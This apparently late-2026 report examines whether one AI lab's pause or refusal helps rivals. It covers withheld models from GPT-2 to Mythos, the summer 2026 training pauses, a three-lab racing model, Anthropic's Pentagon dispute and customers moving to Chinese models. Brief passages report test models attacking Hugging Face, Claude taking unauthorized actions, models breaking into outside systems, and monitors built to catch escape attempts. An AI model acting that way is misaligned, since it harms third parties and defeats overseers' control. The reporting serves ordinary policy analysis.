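One American lab's lead over the next is much shorter than the American lead over China, so a lab that slows down alone has less time before a rival catches up than American labs would have if they slowed down together. No leading lab has announced a complete halt to developing stronger models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld a model or delayed part of their work several times.

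### Withheld models, from GPT-2 to Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text convincingly for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

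By then others had matched it. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that anyone could do the same and that a public model would help people detect generated text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also trained a copy but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI, so OpenAI did persuade one imitator to hold back. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It lost little by waiting because GPT-2 was not a product. Today, a student could not copy a frontier model for $50,000.

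Anthropic's first withheld model had far more commercial value. The company trained an early version of Claude in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic kept the model for safety research because it wanted to test it further and avoid setting off a race, but ChatGPT's release set one off anyway. ChatGPT was already a household name when Claude became available to the general public. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, Anthropic at first offered Claude only to users it had approved, and the general release came with Claude 2 on 11 July 2023.

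Anthropic gave up the chance to be first and delayed public chatbots by a few months at most. OpenAI was already developing its own chatbot rather than picking up work that Anthropic had dropped, and it might well have released ChatGPT sooner if Anthropic had gone first.

In 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At first the company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's delays, quotes the statement.

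OpenAI seems to have reached a similar level by August. That month it slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It was rolling Astra out by early September, according to Fortune (2026). That was about seven months after Anthropic began holding Mythos back and three months after it stopped doing so. The two companies rate risks differently, so the comparison is rough.

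Anthropic withheld Mythos from the market but did not stop developing AI. Its staff could still use the model, and rivals could not distil it without access to it. The company therefore lost sales and time in the public eye, but may have lost little of its technical lead.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

After its test models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI held back some training as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of aligned behaviour.

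Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. On 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some training too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that, after its own incidents in July, the company had stopped riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Some of that training was still on hold in September.

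The two leading labs may therefore have been holding back at the same time without the public knowing. OpenAI complained in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. It also said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI is the only source for that claim. Because both companies paused for weeks in the same season, it is hard to tell whether either gained an advantage over the other.

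### Anthropic's November delays

On 30 November, in the essay that proposed waiting periods for the whole industry, Amodei announced two delays that Anthropic would adopt alone. The company moved the start of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though work on safety, alignment and security is exempt.

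Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A rival two months behind would close most of the gap if Anthropic stopped all its work for six weeks, but the company's other research continues. Lifland estimated that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

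He expects more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He also sees some value in practising the technique before anyone needs a longer wait.

On these estimates, rivals gain almost nothing from Anthropic's restraint, but the world also gains very little time. The delays may still be worthwhile if the new model ends up harder to steal or better aligned, and neither benefit depends on how much the delays slow progress at the frontier.

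Outsiders cannot easily check the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing on 26 October, where false statements carry legal risk. Its products kept to schedule, with new Claude models in September and on 9 November. Investors showed no sign of alarm, and the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day.

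### The promise to pause alone

These delays were voluntary. Anthropic had once made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The March 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

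Anthropic's promise had exceptions for competition. The 2023 text allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025.

Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise in February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer study safety properly. The policy therefore lists recommendations for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science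 officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Here a leading lab applies the displacement objection to itself. Anthropic conceded in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy because of what it expected rivals to do. The point about safety research has some merit, since Amodei thinks the early models were too weak to teach researchers much. But a lab that stops training stronger models keeps the ones it has. It would fall behind the frontier gradually, over months, and could do a good deal of safety research in that time.

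An appendix to the 2026 policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
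- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these requires a pause when a careless rival is level with Anthropic, which is the case that worries people most. Anthropic made clear in April that it could still choose to pause in such cases. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where the appendix does not require it. Pausing alone is now optional for Anthropic, where it was previously required with some exceptions.

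According to Fudan University, the company has also proposed that leading labs slow down or pause together under strict conditions. Tech Trenches dismissed this kind of conditional offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

### A model of three competing labs

Anthropic called this a collective action problem. Gan (2026) models such a problem mathematically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three identical labs chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for research that makes models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. If all three labs use 50% for capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

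A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the future profits of all three. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard from the labs' work. If the labs all work at the same speed, each contributes a third of H. Going slower usually reduces the hazard because safety knowledge grows with time. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

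A lab that arrives early keeps the gain for itself. A lab that survives keeps a basic value B and competes for a prize Π, which stands for commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies its odds of winning the prize against a rival by about 2.5.

Suppose a lab is considering one more month of delay. Let V be the amount by which H would fall if all three labs waited that month.

1. If the lab waits alone, H falls by only V/3.
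2. The lab bears the whole cost of waiting. Later profits are worth 0.25% less, and the lower chance of the prize costs it another 2.5%.
3. It therefore waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least about 8.3%.
4. Under a common rule nobody loses ground to anyone else. The month is worth waiting if V is at least 0.25%, a hurdle 33 times lower.

When each lab chooses for itself, the labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, and the modelled chance of catastrophe is 75%. The common rule that maximises their joint profits cuts that share to 0.06%, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Gan then fixed one lab at a lower share and let the other two respond.

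| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's response | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one lab almost stops, the world gets only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. But contrary to the objection, its two rivals slow down too. With one competitor out of the race, each rival has about an even chance of winning the prize. It has more to lose from a catastrophe and slightly less to gain from extra speed, so its hurdle for waiting falls from 8.3% to about 7.5%.

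Most of the benefit comes from reducing the restrained lab's own third of the hazard. Under Gan's formulas, the risk would still be about 61% if the lab's rivals had stayed at 50%. The restrained lab finishes about four years after the others, and its chance of the prize falls from a third to about 1%. The modelled world is safer even though commercial leadership passes almost entirely to the lab's rivals.

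Under other conditions, the rivals would speed up. Gan shows that when one of N labs holds back slightly, the others slow down if the ratio of the prize to the basic value (Π/B) is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs the threshold is 3, the ratio Gan assumed, so rivals would not react to a very small restraint. With four labs, they would slow down only if the prize were more than eight times the basic value. Rivals are therefore more likely to speed up in a crowded industry, or where coming second is nearly as good as winning.

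Even that would not make one lab's near-stop backfire in this model. If both rivals raised research to 95% of their compute, the most the model allows, the risk would be about 68% by the same formulas, still below 75%. But this result depends on the three labs being equally careful. People who raise the objection think the rivals are more dangerous, and the model includes no such rivals. It also leaves out Chinese labs.

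Gan presents the percentages as a scenario based on assumptions about the future. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that labs would put half their compute into research, then set how much a head start matters so that the model would produce that split. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value produces it. The model also doesn't let labs change course midway, as real labs can. The comparison between one lab acting alone and a common rule is more useful than any single figure.

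Gan also tested what happens if every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety. The labs race harder, raising research to 75% of their compute, but the risk still falls from 75% to about 54%. That is slightly lower than the risk when one lab almost stops. A lab that could get its rivals to copy a safeguard that takes a lot of compute might do more good than by pausing alone.

### Whether rivals copy costly safeguards

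Amodei believes that Anthropic does have this kind of influence, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says that when new employees joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

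The Responsible Scaling Policy is his best example. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. GovAI adds that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments deserve part of the credit, because at a summit in Seoul in 2024 they got 16 companies to promise frameworks of this kind. Publishing a framework also demands far less of a company than promising to stop, and Anthropic itself has given up that promise.

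Companies give up more when they accept embedded evaluators, who see their secrets. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI followed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed that month, also calls for outside auditors or evaluators, though it doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Mowshowitz says the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because protecting intellectual property makes it expensive and annoying. OpenAI seems to have copied a real safeguard, but in a weaker form than Anthropic announced.

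OpenAI's new monitoring system is probably the most expensive safeguard on record. AI systems check what other models do during training and testing, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity being monitored. Anthropic built a similar tool that blocks escape attempts automatically, and it has moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Both companies had just seen their own models break into other organisations' systems, so each had reason enough to take these measures and pause training without the other's example.

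Limited release may be a better example of one lab's restraint influencing another. After Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations, OpenAI also began releasing models to chosen partners first, which reduces sales. But OpenAI had worrying test results of its own, so Anthropic's example may have made the decision easier without causing it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Companies that copy each other's monitoring can still race as hard as before. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy draws its rivals into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence.

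Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to get others to improve, but he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a lab that fell a few months behind during a pause would keep some of its influence over the others, which weakens Anthropic's reason for refusing to promise a pause.

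## Military work refused by Google and Anthropic

Google turned down American military work in 2018, and Anthropic turned down some in 2026. Both times the Defense Department found other suppliers. Refusing a contract differs from delaying a model because the customer still has money and an unfinished job, and can look for another supplier. When a lab delays a model, its rivals continue what they were already building.

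### Google and Project Maven

The Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. Software would pick out objects in the video for human analysts to review. Google supplied image recognition under a contract worth about $9 million, a small part of a programme that began with $70 million. In spring 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned.

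That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

Work on Maven continued. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, took over the contract, and the weapons company Anduril joined the programme that year. Maven's funding reached $221 million in fiscal 2020. By 2024 the system combined satellite, radar and other data, and could send an officer's decision to fire straight to a weapon. In February 2024 it helped the military narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. By March 2026, nearly 25,000 US personnel were using it.

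Maven would probably have grown just as much if Google had kept working on it. At least 21 companies have worked on it, and by 2018 many of them could do image recognition. Google's departure may have affected the limits on the work more than its growth. Palantir has made no promise like Google's about weapons. If Google had stayed, its employees would probably have objected again as Maven moved from labelling video to recommending targets. Their objections had already stopped one contract, but they had no say in Maven once Google left.

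Google lost little at first, since $9 million was a trivial sum for the company. In October 2018 it also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. The employees who resigned did so over the $9 million contract, before Google gave it up, so the refusal probably helped the company keep staff.

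Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In July the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, when it launched in December.

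Google's refusal does not appear to have produced a binding rule. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, before the refusal. In 2020 the department adopted ethical principles for AI, which its advisers had begun to draft soon after the Google protest. These applied to every contractor's work, but the department had written them and could reinterpret them. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI and required every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use".

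### The two uses Anthropic refused

By then Anthropic was supplying Maven, the programme that Google had left. The Pentagon had begun building Claude into it in late 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It also records that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

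In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions before Claude could join GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. They exchanged draft contract language from December until early March. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

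Once the department has bought a technology, it wants to be free to use it for any lawful purpose and will not let a private vendor dictate how, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. This is a reasonable position for an elected government, and Anthropic accepted part of it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed that military decisions belong to the department and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

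Amodei gave a different reason for each exception. He argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said today's models were too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

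Amodei refused the demand on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude in defence contracts, which left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

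### Who took the work, and on what terms

OpenAI reached an agreement in principle with the Pentagon within hours of the designation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. The Pentagon later signed contracts with Google and xAI. In June it was testing all three companies' models as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

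OpenAI claimed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its deal had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It listed the same two prohibitions as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and its restrictions largely followed existing law and Pentagon policy. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who warned that the department could later change the policies the contract relied on. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about mass surveillance "misleading at best".

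On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that relies on purchased personal data, the example Amodei had used. The department also said that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, acknowledged that the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered.

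| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | By contract only | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its cleared staff take part |

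OpenAI's limit on surveillance ended up close to Anthropic's and is in one respect broader, because it is not confined to mass surveillance. However, the word "intentional" leaves room for data on Americans that the system gathers by accident. OpenAI accepted a weaker limit on weapons. Its contract forbids only what the law or the department's own policy already forbids, and the policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a flexible standard. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording gives a date for the weapons directive, but elsewhere it refers only to "applicable" law and directives.

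OpenAI also relies on a technical limit. It supplies its models only through the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is a real obstacle to fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's terms had no equivalent. But a model in a data centre can still help choose targets, as Claude did through Maven.

Hegseth's memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in all new AI contracts, so Google and xAI presumably accepted it too. Palantir's chief technology officer said Maven's replacement models also included Nemotron, an open-weight model from the chipmaker Nvidia. The maker of an open-weight model cannot watch how the military uses it or switch it off. A buyer can therefore avoid the risk of a vendor's refusal by using an open model, if one is good enough for the job.

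There is no public evidence that any company has taken on the two uses Anthropic refused. Anthropic was willing to continue the rest of the work, such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but the customer moved it to other suppliers because Anthropic would not also agree to those two uses.

### Seven months to replace Claude

Replacing Claude took much longer than signing OpenAI. The US military used Claude in the campaign against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February, the day after the designation. Claude helped to suggest and rank targets through Maven, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Anthropic offered its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition required.

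Hegseth had given the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. In late September, staff were still using it for intelligence work and operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play".

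The department needed about seven months for the changeover, despite strong incentives to move quickly. It had a public quarrel with Anthropic, a deadline, and contracts with several of Anthropic's strongest competitors. The slow changeover also suggests that the military found Claude hard to do without. Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and the department kept negotiating with Anthropic for a contract after announcing the ban.

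### The court rulings

The government had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) issued an injunction in March that suspended the wider ban but left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI providers. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. She also found that the designation before her violated the law it was based on. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

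The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

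Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on Anthropic training the model and being able, in theory, to push updates to it. OpenAI keeps more control, since it runs and updates its own safeguards while the military uses its models. Under the court's reasoning, a defence secretary who fell out with OpenAI might be able to designate it too. Every AI supplier now has to consider that risk before refusing a use, so Anthropic's refusal may have made later refusals harder.

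Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the rest of the federal government may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

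Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Asked whether the department still used Claude, he ruled out war and supply chain activities, which leaves room for other uses. The White House has been friendlier than the Pentagon, and Trump praised Amodei after two meetings in late September.

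### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts, including the one worth up to $200 million, and an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. dropped a planned investment of several hundred million dollars. Anthropic told the appeals court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported that by November the company was claiming billions in missed business. Anthropic had a legal interest in claiming large losses, and no court has assessed its estimates.

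Most of that feared loss came from the government's attempt to cut Anthropic off from other customers, which an ordinary buyer changing suppliers could not do. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November, the largest ever. The dispute also won it some customers. In the days after the refusal, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT.

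Almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, Townhall reported, and some later filed a court brief on Anthropic's side. In March, OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. OpenAI thus had more visible trouble with its staff after taking the work than Anthropic did after refusing it. Google had similar trouble in 2018, while it still held the Maven contract.

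This pressure probably helped produce the surveillance clause. OpenAI amended its contract within three days of announcing it, after what The Intercept (2026) called widespread criticism of its vague terms. At the time, OpenAI's own employees were publicly backing a competitor, and Anthropic's refusal had drawn attention to the wording. The clause binds only OpenAI and the department, and other suppliers are not required to ask for one.

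### Contracts compared with a pause

The Pentagon knew what it wanted, had money set aside and was already paying three of Anthropic's competitors, so it could formally replace the company in an afternoon. When a lab pauses the training of stronger models, there is no such order for a rival to fill. The lab's existing models stay on sale, so its customers have less reason to leave than the Pentagon had, at least until a competitor offers something clearly better.

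Substitutes are also scarcer in frontier research. Many companies could label drone footage in 2018, but only a handful can train a frontier model, and they are already trying to build the next one. If one lab paused, some of its engineers or investors might move to these rivals. Otherwise, the rivals would gain mainly by catching up with the paused lab.

The dispute may be a better guide to how a government would react. If officials regarded a lab's next model as essential to national security, they could threaten a lab that paused alone with exclusion or the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened Anthropic. No court has decided whether that act could force a company to train a model it considers unsafe. A government-ordered pause would not carry this risk.

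## Who would gain customers, and how careful they are

Most companies can change AI suppliers more easily than the Pentagon could, because they have no classified systems to rebuild. Many American firms already use Chinese models for part of their work, even though no US lab has left the market. These firms' choices give some idea of who would gain customers during a pause, and government tests and outside ratings help show how careful those developers are.

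### American firms that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. Their report, by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), concluded that American firms already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of that use is hard to track. The committees questioned three companies:

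- Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, quoted its chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling Qwen "fast and cheap".
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model, Composer 2, on top of Kimi K2.5 from the Beijing company Moonshot.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, reviews code with two models. It sends simpler work to Kimi K2.6 and harder work to an American frontier model, according to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*. DoorDash said this worked better than its earlier system and cost less.

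*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility. None of them listed the developer's safety practices. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the small unit of text developers charge by). A company can also retrain an open-weight model on its own data.

Uren also cites figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of its American token requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share could be lower in the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen to compare prices. But OpenRouter's records also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own computers, which could make it higher.

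The chairs had a political purpose. They announced the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) with a subtitle accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. They compared these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work.

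Their evidence of adoption is fairly good, because it comes partly from the companies' own documents, but their evidence of harm to those companies is weaker. Uren calls the discussion of security risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system can have hidden flaws, and notes that DoorDash already treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

These firms adopted Chinese models even though American labs had not paused and were releasing new models as fast as they could.

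### How much revenue would follow

Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast that American labs dominate the market for the most capable and secure AI, while Chinese labs supply most of the cheap AI that customers can control themselves. DoorDash buys both kinds. A pause would mainly affect the market for the most capable and secure AI, where Chinese labs are weaker.

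Revenue lost by American labs would not necessarily reach Chinese ones, as ChinaTalk argues, and one reason is that Chinese labs charge less. At the widest price gap Uren mentions, a customer who moved work costing $100 at an American lab to a Chinese developer would pay it little more than $3. A customer who downloaded the model and ran it privately might pay the developer nothing. Other customers would keep using today's American models and never spend the extra money that a better one would have earned.

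If every open-weight token cost a thirtieth as much as a closed one, the 60% of OpenRouter's tokens that went to open-weight models would account for less than 5% of spending. The real share is probably higher, because 30 times is the upper end of the price gap. Still, a large share of use can bring in a small share of revenue. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, earned only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

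Chinese models may not stay so cheap. The House chairs point out that their developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs more than earlier Chinese open models. If customers came to depend on Chinese models during a long pause, the developers could charge more later.

Politics could also push customers away from Chinese models. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, could replace them with its own Grok models. If the US government ordered a pause, it could also discourage companies from switching to Chinese models.

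### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month, creating a small natural experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, studied how the ban affected programmers. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

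They compared the change in Italian users' activity with the change among users in Austria and France, more than 8,000 people in all. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences that affected all three countries alike. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two business days, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from the usual 2.4%, and then recovered. Their total activity did not fall measurably, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

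Italians also searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and used the anonymity network Tor more. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time finding ways around the ban.

The economists replaced this paper a year later with a larger study that reached a different result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record any productive activity in the first two business days, perhaps because they no longer spent time on ChatGPT's faulty code. The evidence of VPN use remained, but the economists now called it tentative.

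A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that Italian programmers' productivity fell 8.7% immediately after the ban. According to its appendix, people who got around the ban would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

The three estimates disagree about productivity, and none measures how many people moved to a competitor. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard were still accessible, although Anthropic was then offering Claude only to approved users. The episode suggests that some people will go to some trouble to keep a product they like. During a pause, they could keep using it without that trouble. But a VPN can only reach a service that is running somewhere, so if American labs stopped making stronger models, customers who wanted one would eventually have to use a foreign developer's.

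### Safety practices compared

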